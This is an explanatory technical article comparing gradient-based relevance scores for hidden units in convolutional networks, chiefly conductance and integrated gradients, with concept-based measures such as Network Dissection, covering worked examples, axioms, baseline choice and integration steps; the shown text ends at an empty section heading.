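# Attribution to hidden units in convolutional networks, compared with concept-based measures

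## Two questions about a hidden unit

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models, common in image recognition, that pass an image through many layers of numerical filters and then output a class such as "boat" or "cat". The filters between input and output are the network's hidden units. Researchers describe a hidden unit in two ways. An attribution method gives it a relevance score, which measures how much the unit contributed to a particular prediction. A concept-based measure gives it a concept score, which measures how well the unit's activity matches something a person can name, such as "water" or "wheel". The two calculations have little in common, and a unit can score high on one and near zero on the other.

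### What a convolutional classifier computes

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At every position a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Filter $k$ at position $p$ therefore outputs

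$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{j}\sum_{q} w_{k,j}(q)\, a_j(p+q)\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over the channels of the layer below and $q$ over the positions that the filter covers. The grid of outputs for one image is the filter's activation map. The next layer applies its own filters to all of these maps at once, and so on upwards. VGG-16, the network that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, has 13 convolutional layers, and the last of them alone contains 512 filters.

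From here on, "unit" means one such filter, or channel, taken over all positions of its activation map. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) instead uses the word for any single number computed from the input, including weighted combinations of channels. "Neuron" here means one position in one map, though many authors use it for the whole channel.

Above the last convolutional layer, the network condenses the maps into one number per class, the class score $S_c$. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in the preprint of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, explain the score before softmax. This is a good choice because the probability of "boat" rises whenever the score for "bus" falls, even if the score for "boat" has not changed.

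Much of the literature on attribution uses the gradient of the class score with respect to a unit, $\partial S_c/\partial a_k(p)$. This is the rate at which the score changes when the unit's activation at position $p$ increases slightly and the rest of the layer stays fixed. If the gradient is 2, an increase of 0.01 in the activation raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation computes gradients by working from the output back through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to compute the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the weights and then adjusts the weights, whereas an explanation leaves them unchanged.

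### Dependence and resemblance

If we split the network at one hidden layer, the class score is $S_c(x) = g_c(h(x))$, where $h$ is everything up to and including that layer and $g_c$ is everything above it. The first question is whether the output depends on a given unit, which is determined by $g_c$ at the values $h$ produces for the image. The second is whether the unit responds to something nameable, which depends only on $h$. Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly limit themselves to the second question. They study explanations that aim to approximate, in human-readable form, the function from the input to the unit's activation, and set aside explanations of what the unit does to the output.

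The most direct way to test dependence is ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring what changes. Bau and colleagues force a unit to output zero, without retraining or altering the rest of the network, and measure how well the network still separates one class from all the others. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a filter's bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU outputs zero at every position, and record how far the score of the top class drops on a single image. Ablation can miss dependence when units are redundant. If two units carry the same signal and the next layer takes the larger of them, removing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, although the prediction depends on the pair.

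Measuring how closely a unit resembles a concept requires no intervention on the network. *Network Dissection* (2017), the best-known concept-based method, compares the places where a unit is most active with image regions that carry a concept label, which requires only a forward pass. The calculation uses nothing above the unit, so scrambling every weight in $g_c$ would wreck the classifier but leave every concept score in the layer unchanged.

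Several authors distinguish a unit's response to a concept from its causal role in the prediction. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that a part of a model represents a learned concept only if it is active when instances of the concept appear and removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection tests only the first condition. Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or plays a causal role. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) divide methods into those that measure the similarity between a concept and a neuron's activity and those that look for a causal relationship. They also warn that a successful probe, a classifier trained on a layer's activations to detect a concept, may have found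 a correlation that the network does not use.

In the common vocabulary, a unit or layer *encodes* a concept if one can read the concept off its activity, and the network *uses* the concept if its output would change with the concept. Relevance scores concern use. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) introduce conductance, an attribution method for hidden units, and state in the published version of the paper that their claims are "about importance, and not about interpretability". They concede in the same sentence that people mostly study importance to interpret what a neuron does.

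### Four units in one layer

A small example with invented figures shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose a classifier has a class "harbour", and the layer of interest has four units. The network averages each activation map over its positions, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds the results to get the score for "harbour". The image is a winter photograph of a quay. The baseline, the reference input for measuring contributions, is a black image on which all four units have zero activation.

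| Unit | Mean activation | Weight to "harbour" | Relevance score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky unit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 for "sky" |
| Ripple unit | 2 | +2 | +4 | 0.01 at best |
| Snow unit | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.20 for "snow" |
| Boat unit | 2 | +1.5 | +3 | 0.22 for "boat" |

The relevance score is the unit's weight times the change in its mean activation from the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this equals conductance whenever the network is linear above the layer. The four contributions add up to 5.5, the score for "harbour". Ablation gives the same contributions here, since removing the ripple unit lowers the score to 1.5 and removing the snow unit raises it to 7. In a real network, which has more non-linear layers above, the methods give different results, so the choice between them matters. The concept score is an overlap between 0 and 1. An overlap of 0.2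 is already a strong match, and Bau and colleagues listed units with an overlap as low as 0.04.

The sky unit has a high concept score and zero relevance because it detects sky but does not affect the score for "harbour". The zero holds only for this class, and the same unit could have a large weight to "airfield". Relevance is measured for a unit, a class and an image (or averaged over images), whereas a concept score is measured for a unit and a collection of labelled pictures. It is common for a detector to have no weight to one particular class. A unit with no connection to any class, however, is unlikely to become a sky detector, because training changes the weights that feed a unit only in so far as the unit affects the prediction error.

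**The ripple unit** is the opposite, with the highest relevance in the layer and a concept score near zero. Perhaps it responds to the pattern of small waves between moored hulls, which a person could name but nobody has labelled. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from Broden, the method's collection of annotated images. Or the unit may respond to a pattern that people do not use at all. Freiesleben's example is a texture typical of sweaters, which is a reliable cue for a classifier but irrelevant to a human.

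A unit can also have no meaning of its own and still affect the output. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) models the activations of all channels at one position as $x = \alpha s + \beta d$. Here $\alpha$ is the amount of a concept present, $s$ is the direction in which the network encodes it, and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. A set of weights $w$ recovers $\alpha$ if $w\cdot s = 1$ and $w\cdot d = 0$. For example, if there are two units with $s = (1,0)$ and $d = (1,1)$, their activations are $\alpha+\beta$ and $\beta$, and the weights that recover $\alpha$ are $(1,-1)$. The second unit contains no information about the concept, but the layer above must subtract its activation from the first unit's to recover $\alpha$. An attribution method would rightly give the second unit a large score whenever $\beta$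 is large, even though a search for its concept would find none.

The snow unit has a high concept score but negative relevance, because snow is evidence against "harbour". Its activation doesn't show whether it supports or opposes a class, because ReLU outputs are never negative, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. That depends on the weights above the unit. Concept scores have no sign either, so ranking units by concept score puts the snow unit beside the boat unit, although they push the prediction in opposite directions.

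Negative weights also make neurons one layer up harder to label. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes how to construct a neuron that encodes the absence of a concept, using a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept and a positive one from a neuron that detects something else. For example, the neuron's output could be high for boats without snow. An overlap measure restricted to single labels could at best label this neuron "boat", which would leave out the absence of snow.

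**The boat unit** scores high on both counts. People who explain networks usually take this case for granted, and it does occur. In the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues, the four units whose removal most impairs recognition of the class "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

Across the four invented units, the correlation between relevance and concept score is about −0.64. This shows only that the definitions allow a negative correlation. A layer of mostly boat units could produce a strong positive correlation, and a layer full of ripple units could produce none. Only measurements on trained networks can show which kinds of unit they contain, and in what proportion.

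### Why people want the scores to agree

A relevance score is hard to interpret by itself. In the network studied by Dhamdhere and colleagues, learning that filter 52 of an early layer contributed a fifth of a prediction tells a person very little until someone looks at the images on which the filter matters and finds that it picks out glare. They suggest labelling every filter by hand so that explanations can be given in plain language, with perhaps half of a prediction due to shape and 20% to glare. This works only if the relevant units can be labelled accurately, a risk they accept. They argue that attribution to the network's own filters accounts for the whole prediction, though the result may be less intuitive than an explanation that starts from human concepts. Explanations that start from human concepts may be incomplete, since nobody can be sure that the list of concepts includes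 everything the prediction depends on.

Conversely, a label does not show whether a unit affects the network's behaviour. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers too often assume that a property of a single neuron does affect it. A relevance score is one way to check. It also helps researchers choose which neurons to label. Su-In Lee (2022) says in lecture slides for a University of Washington course that the interpretation of neurons is often ad hoc because nobody knows in advance which ones deserve attention. In the 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues report that 5 to 10 filters out of 5,484 account for the classification of any one image, so ranking them by relevance would considerably reduce the work of labelling.

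*Interpreting and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Islam and Tushar, 2021), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, computes both kinds of score for the same units and presents the relevance scores as verification of the concept scores. "Verification" is too strong, because the sky unit's two scores disagree completely and neither is wrong. A disagreement is therefore no evidence that either measure has failed, and a correlation would be a finding about the network rather than a test of the measures. Islam and Tushar also take absolute values before summing the attributions, which would give the snow unit a relevance of 1.5 and make it indistinguishable from a unit that supports the class.

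## Path-integral attribution for hidden units

The relevance scores in the "harbour" example were exact because everything above the layer was linear. When the layers above are non-linear, a gradient taken at the input image can be misleading. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a minimal example, in which a network doubles its input, $y = 2x$, and then caps the result at 1, $z = \min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints a maximum, but the argument needs a minimum.) At $x = 1$ the cap is in force, so a small change in $y$ does not change $z$, and the gradient is zero. Yet raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $z$ from 0 to 1, entirely through $y$. Path-integral methods deal with this problem, known as saturation, by adding up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

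### Splitting integrated gradients at a layer

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 as an attribution method for pixels. Let $S(x)$ be the score of one class for the image $x$, and let $x'$ be the baseline. The images $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ form a straight line from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the finished image at $\alpha = 1$. If the baseline is black, the picture simply brightens along the way. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

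$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

which is the pixel's total change times the average gradient along the line.

With the network split at a hidden layer as before, $S(x) = g(h(x))$, and $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in that layer. A pixel can affect the score only through the layer, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

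Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the conductance of neuron $j$ for pixel $i$ as the part of $\mathrm{IG}_i$ that comes from that neuron's term:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These numbers can be arranged in a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to the pixel's integrated gradient, and each column adds up to the neuron's total conductance, $\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_{ij}$. Dhamdhere and colleagues rank neurons by the column totals and use the separate entries to show which parts of an image matter through a given filter. To visualise this, they add the entries over each pixel's three colour values and scale the pixel's brightness by the result.

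Completeness follows in two lines. The first adds up the table by rows instead of columns, and the second applies the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i,$$
$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}\, S(\gamma(\alpha))\, d\alpha = S(x) - S(x').$$

The scores therefore divide up the change in class score from the baseline, which is smaller than the full class score if the baseline image has a positive score. The argument also holds only if every route from the pixels to the output passes through the layer. In residual networks, shortcut connections skip layers, so the channels inside a skipped block account for only part of the change.

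A unit's score is the sum of the conductances of its neurons, so a unit that strongly raises the network's output at some positions and lowers it at others can still have a small score. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, computed integrated-gradients contributions for the channels of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They separated positive from negative contributions before summing over positions. In the early layers, the sizes of the two were strongly correlated, so channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. The correlation weakened with depth.

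Cancellation also happens between the routes from one neuron to the output. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, apply the chain rule at every layer, which gives a separate contribution for each route from pixel to output. The contributions of all routes through a neuron sum to its conductance, and the conductances of a channel's neurons sum to the channel's score. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, they found a neuron in the first hidden layer that is active on images of a 3 but has almost no conductance to the class "3". Its 16,384 routes to the output carry substantial positive and negative contributions, which nearly cancel. A neuron can therefore have a conductance near zero even when the layers above use its output.

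### Neuron Integrated Gradients

Computed directly from the definition, total conductance requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators in the software library TensorFlow, and the calculation scaled so badly that they limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way around this. Along the straight line of images, pixel $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. Moving the sum over pixels inside the integral therefore gives

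$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j} \left[\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x'_i)\right] d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j(\gamma(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the image moves away from the baseline, so the simplified formula has no separate terms for individual pixels.

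Geometrically, the layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the image brightens, this point moves along a curve from $h(x')$ to $h(x)$, and total conductance is the path integral of the gradient along that curve.

Shrikumar and colleagues call their implementation Neuron Integrated Gradients. It needs only the gradients that standard software already provides:

1. Create $n$ images, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(n)}$, at equal intervals along the line from the baseline $x^{(0)}$ to the input $x^{(n)}$.
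2. Run the baseline and each of these images through the network and record the activations of the layer.
3. Backpropagate the class score to the layer for each of the $n$ images. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons in the layer.
4. For each neuron, multiply the gradient at each image by the change in activation since the previous image, and add up the products.

In symbols, the estimate is

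$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S(x^{(m)})}{\partial h_j}\,\Big(h_j(x^{(m)}) - h_j(x^{(m-1)})\Big).$$

Adding the estimates over the positions of a channel gives the unit's score.

With five steps, $y$ in the capped network takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the sum is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, while the true conductance is 1. The missing 0.2 comes from the third step, during which $y$ reaches the cap. With 15 steps the estimate rises to 0.93. In larger networks built from ReLU and max-pooling, the gradient is also constant between kinks, so only steps that cross a kink introduce an error.

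Summing over all pixels loses track of where in the image a neuron's contribution came from. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, recover some of this information by summing $\mathrm{Cond}_{ij}$ over only the pixels in a chosen region. At each point on the line, they move just those pixels slightly further towards the finished image and record how much each neuron's activation changes. This scores every neuron in the layer without computing the full table. They used it to find the neurons that respond to one of two traffic lights in a photograph.

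### A new straight line gives different scores

A simpler way to extend integrated gradients to a hidden layer is to treat the layer as the input and integrate along a straight line from $h(x')$ to $h(x)$. This generally gives a different result from conductance. In the published version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this idea to Shrikumar and colleagues, but the formula that Shrikumar and colleagues derived follows the curve that the images produce and equals conductance.

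To see the difference, take a layer with two neurons, $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2^2$, and the output $g(y) = y_1\sqrt{y_2}$. For positive inputs the whole network computes the product $x_1x_2$. Let the baseline be $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input. The gradients at the hidden layer are

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_1} = \sqrt{y_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_2} = \frac{y_1}{2\sqrt{y_2}}.$$

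Conductance follows the curve $y = (\alpha, \alpha^2)$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 1\, d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}_2 = \int_0^1 \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha}\cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac12.$$

The new straight line is $y = (t, t)$, and along it the two neurons receive

$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{t}\, dt = \tfrac23, \qquad \int_0^1 \frac{t}{2\sqrt{t}}\, dt = \tfrac13.$$

Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. They differ because the straight line passes through activations that never occur as the image brightens. At the line's midpoint $y_2 = 0.5$, but the half-bright image produces $y_2 = 0.25$. The gradient for the first neuron is $\sqrt{y_2}$, so the larger $y_2$ on the straight line raises that neuron's score.

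If the second neuron computes $x_2^q$ and the output is $y_1 y_2^{1/q}$, the network still computes $x_1x_2$, but the straight line assigns the first neuron a share of $q/(q+1)$, which approaches 1 as $q$ grows. With $q = 99$ that share is 99%, while conductance still assigns one half. Someone who cares only about $g$ might accept the uneven split, since the output grows in proportion to $y_1$ but much more slowly with $y_2$. Conductance looks like the better choice here for explaining how the network got from the image to the class.

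Conductance has an odd property of its own, however. Along a straight line in the hidden layer, a neuron's score contains the factor $h_j(x) - h_j(x')$, so a neuron with the same activation on the baseline and on the image always scores zero. Conductance guarantees nothing of the kind. Suppose a single input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, with $y_1 = x$, $y_2 = 4x(1-x)$ and the output $y_1y_2$. The second neuron peaks halfway and falls back to zero. Its conductance is

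$$\int_0^1 x\,(4 - 8x)\, dx = -\tfrac23,$$

and the first neuron's is $+2/3$. A real unit that prefers mid-grey could behave in the same way. It would be silent on the black baseline and on the finished image, and conductance would still count it as evidence against the class. This matters for a comparison with concept scores, which depend on a unit's activity on finished images and not on darkened versions of them.

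*Interpretability*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the straight line with an axiom about coordinates. If the layer's axes are rotated so that the activation vector, measured from the baseline, lies along one of them, that axis should receive all the attribution, because the others are inactive. The straight line always meets this condition, but the curve often fails it, as the mid-grey neuron shows even without a rotation. Apollo Research justifies the axiom on the grounds that hidden layers have no obviously privileged axes. That seems less true of a convolutional layer, where ReLU acts on each channel separately and a rotation would mix the units whose relevance is in question.

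### What the axioms establish

Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer the curve because of an axiom they call partition consistency. It applies when the inputs and hidden neurons fall into matching groups, and each hidden group depends only on its own group of inputs. The scores in each hidden group must then have the same sum as the scores of its inputs. In the worked example, $x_1$ alone feeds $y_1$ and $x_2$ alone feeds $y_2$. Integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input, so each neuron must also receive 1/2. Conductance satisfies the axiom, but the split of 2/3 and 1/3 does not.

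Their published paper combines this with three other axioms: linearity, insensitivity and completeness. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the weighted sum of their scores. Insensitivity requires a score of zero for a neuron that never affects the output. By the paper's Theorem 1, any method with these three properties is a weighted average of path integrals in the hidden layer, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The paths may depend on the image, the baseline and the layers below, but not on the layers above. The proof covers only bounded, discrete domains. It represents the attribution as a flow through a grid of activation values, from the baseline to the input, and splits the flow into paths.

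Theorem 2 shows that a method cannot satisfy partition consistency if it draws a single path without regard to the layers below, as the straight-line method does. If such a method were consistent, then whenever the lower layers simply copied the inputs, every neuron would have to receive the integrated gradient of the input it copies. For $g = y_1\sqrt{y_2}$, these values are 2/3 and 1/3. If the lower layers are instead $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2^2$, the method uses the same path and still returns 2/3 and 1/3, but partition consistency requires 1/2 and 1/2. The paper uses the mirror image of this example, with the first input squared, and gives 2/3 for a score that should be 1/3. The error doesn't affect the proof, because neither value equals 1/2.

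Theorem 3 states that conductance satisfies all four axioms. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't claim it is the only method that does. They call the curve that the images produce "arguably the most natural" choice, and they say proving uniqueness would require another axiom. Partition consistency is also of little help in practice, because neighbouring filters in a convolutional network take input from the same pixels, so the layers rarely divide into separate groups.

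The theory for pixels had a more serious flaw. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients claimed that only path methods satisfy linearity, insensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions). It took this result from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on sharing a joint cost, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. But a class score can fall as well as rise, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem fails without Friedman's restrictions.

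Their counterexample uses $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. On the first leg $x_1$ is zero, so the output doesn't change. On the second leg the output rises from 0 to 1 and $x_1$ receives $+1$. On the third leg it falls back to 0 and $x_2$ receives $-1$. The attribution $(1,-1)$ sums to zero, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. The 2017 claim rested on a theorem about monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. Since $F$ never decreases here when an input grows, a monotone path can't produce a negative attribution, and neither can an average of monotone paths. So the four axioms allow methods that the theorem was supposed to exclude.

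Adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity repairs the claim. This axiom requires that no input receive a negative score if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline towards their final values. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for functions with continuous gradients, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, insensitivity and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. In outline, they add a steep linear function to $F$ so that the sum never decreases, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and use linearity to subtract the added function's contribution. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided that almost all paths touch the kinks only on a set of measure zero.

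The repair doesn't cover hidden layers, since conductance can violate the new axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the curve in the hidden layer need not be monotone. For example, the mid-grey neuron received $-2/3$ although the output $y_1y_2$ never falls when either (non-negative) activation grows. Theorem 1 of the conductance paper avoids the problem because it allows paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues say it is an open question whether a similar theorem holds for continuous functions.

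The repaired axioms also do not single out the straight line between images. The 2017 paper argued that it is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally, but Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found other paths in 2021 that do the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restores uniqueness among monotone paths by adding affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a network, its input and its baseline are all converted to a different linear scale, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Squaring is not a linear change of scale, so a straight line in the hidden layer could satisfy the axiom and still give 2/3 and 1/3 in the worked case.

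Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also point out that integrated gradients is sometimes undefined. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the two inputs are equal at every point on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it. Software then returns a value that depends on its convention for ties.

### Choosing a baseline

Conductance compares an image with a baseline, so the choice of baseline affects every score. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the integrated-gradients formula into two factors, the distance between input and baseline and the gradients accumulated along the path between them. The baseline affects both factors, as it does in conductance, where the change in a neuron's activation replaces the distance.

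A black image is a common baseline, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this kind of default "often pathological". Black is itself a visual feature. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, a blackbird's black pixels receive no attribution because they match the baseline. Hidden units have the same problem. If a neuron's receptive field is black in both the input and the baseline, its activation stays constant along the line between them and its conductance is zero, even if the network relies on that neuron to recognise the bird. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also objects that the dim images near a black baseline lie outside the training data, so training did not constrain the gradients there.

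Researchers have proposed several replacements, including the average image, a blurred copy of the input and an image of another class. Switching can have a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested pixel attributions on 500 ImageNet images with an 18-layer residual network, to show that a new method is less sensitive to the baseline. On DiffID, a quality score where higher is better, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred one.

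There is less evidence for hidden neurons. Liu and colleagues compared black, grey, white and average baselines for the neuron in their digit network that is active on images of a 3. The strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 routes from this neuron to the output were mostly the same under all four baselines, with an overlap generally above 0.8. The neuron's net contribution varied somewhat more. On a few images, almost all routes changed sign between two baselines because the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on those baselines. The activation therefore rises from one baseline to the image and falls from the other, which gives the routes opposite signs. These results come from one neuron in a small network without convolutions, so they are weak evidence that attributions in a large image classifier would be as stable.

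Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline determines what the scores explain. If the baseline is a photograph of a boat and the input is a photograph of a cat, the scores explain the change from boat to cat. With a blank baseline, they explain the output itself, apart from whatever the blank image produces. A user with no particular comparison in mind can average over many baselines, such as a sample of training images. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews this approach, known as Expected Gradients, and reports that it makes attributions more stable. Completeness then holds in a modified form, with the scores adding up to $S(x)$ minus the average of $S$ over the baselines. The same averaging works for conductance, though the amount of computation grows with the number of baselines.

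A straight-line path in the hidden layer also needs a baseline for the activations, which is difficult to choose. Apollo Research considers zero and the average activation over a dataset and finds neither satisfactory. A layer's average activation usually differs from what the layer would compute from the average activation of the layer below, so the attributions of successive layers are inconsistent with each other. Conductance avoids this because its hidden baseline is always $h(x')$, the activation that the baseline image produces.

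Some critics reject the whole framework. One commenter on Apollo Research's post, for example, sees no reason to care about gradients at the baseline and doubts that any sensible method can deliver completeness. The reply is that scores with no fixed total would hardly be attributions. Completeness matters less than this exchange suggests for ranking the units of a layer, because a ranking needs only relative sizes. It matters more for a claim such as "half of the prediction is due to shape".

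### Gradient noise and the number of steps

Gradients in deep networks can fluctuate sharply between one image and the next, and integrating along a line smooths the fluctuations only in part. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a result about how sensitive the pixel scores are to small changes in the image. If the gradient itself varies smoothly, the score of pixel $i$ changes by at most

$$M + \frac{r_i}{2}L$$

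per unit of change in the image, where $M$ is the steepest slope in the direction of that pixel, $r_i$ is the pixel's range of values and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. With ReLU or max functions the gradient jumps at the kinks, and no such limit need exist. Two nearly identical images may then receive quite different scores. The theorem is about pixels, but conductance relies on the same kind of gradient.

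One remedy is to add random noise to the input several times and average the results. Another is to change the path so that it avoids regions with erratic gradients, or so that it starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. For hidden units, Melander and colleagues chose integrated gradients over the product of activation and gradient at the final image, which is prone to noisy fluctuations.

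The number of steps is a separate source of error and is easier to control. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for differentiable functions, the gap between the sum of the scores and $S(x) - S(x')$ equals the error of the numerical integral. A user can therefore increase the number of steps until the gap is small. However, a small gap does not guarantee accurate scores for individual units, because their errors can cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues also test whether the ranking stays the same, which is a better safeguard when the ranking is what matters.

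Neuron Integrated Gradients estimates the change in activation from one image to the next, which adds a second approximation to the sum over gradients. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a method for tabular data that uses finite differences in a similar way. On a synthetic problem with 100 features, its completeness error roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. The capped network fits this pattern, with an error of 1/5 at five steps and 1/15 at fifteen.

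The number of steps needed depends on the network. In the digit network of Liu and colleagues, the completeness error was below 1% even at 8 steps. But at 8 steps every route from the neuron also scored exactly zero on 179 images, compared with 38 images at 16 steps, presumably because the neuron was inactive at all the sampled points. At 64 steps, the strongest routes agreed with those at 512 steps on more than 90% of entries for the vast majority of images. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, a much larger image classifier, needed more steps. Its error for the class "pill bottle" was 1.8% at 128 steps and 0.2% at 512. Language models can converge even more slowly, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three of them and 1,000 for a fourth.

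How a method treats noise can also affect the number of steps needed. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) varied the steps from 8 to 64 on the convolutional network InceptionV3 and found that more steps improved the pixel attributions, especially for variants designed to reduce noise.

Studies of hidden units in convolutional networks often use few integration steps. Shrikumar and colleagues compared 10 steps with 100 on a small digit classifier, measuring how well the scores predicted the effect of removing neurons. The average error changed by less than 0.2%, while the running time nearly doubled. Melander and colleagues used 10 steps throughout for ResNet-50. That may well be enough for averages over 50,000 images, but the score of a single unit on a single image is worth checking with more steps.

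## Gradients, internal influence, DeepLIFT and Shapley values for hidden units

Conductance multiplies the gradient at a neuron by the change in the neuron's activation and adds up the products along a path of images. Most other relevance scores need less computation because they use only the activation, only the gradient, or a combination of the two at a single image. In the formulas below, $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on the image, $h'_j$ is its activation on the baseline, and $g$ is the part of the network above the layer. As before, the score of a unit is the sum of the scores of the neurons in its channel.

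### Activation and gradient

The simplest score is the activation $h_j$. It does not depend on anything above the layer, so it ranks the units in the same order for every class. In the "harbour" example, the sky unit ranks first with a mean activation of 3, although its weight to "harbour" is zero. The snow unit gets a score of +1, although it lowers the class score.

Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, score each unit by how strongly its activation correlates with the class score. They record the unit's activation maps for 300 images of a class, compress them with principal component analysis, and search for the transformations of the maps and of the class score that correlate most strongly. The absolute value of this correlation is the unit's score. They found no correlation between a unit's score and its mean or maximum activation. In the first layer of an 18-layer residual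 network, a unit that consistently responded to the cat ranked last for the class "Egyptian cat", while one that responded to objects beside the cat ranked second. But a correlation doesn't show that the class score depends on the unit. If photographs taken under clear skies happen to show more boats, the sky unit will correlate with "harbour" even though its weight is zero.

The gradient $\partial g/\partial h_j$ has the opposite problem, since it does not measure how active the neuron is. The boat unit's gradient is +1.5 whether or not the picture contains a boat. The size of a gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we halve the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and double its outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same but the unit's gradient doubles. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward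 pass, so it would give the snow unit a score of zero.

### Gradient times activation

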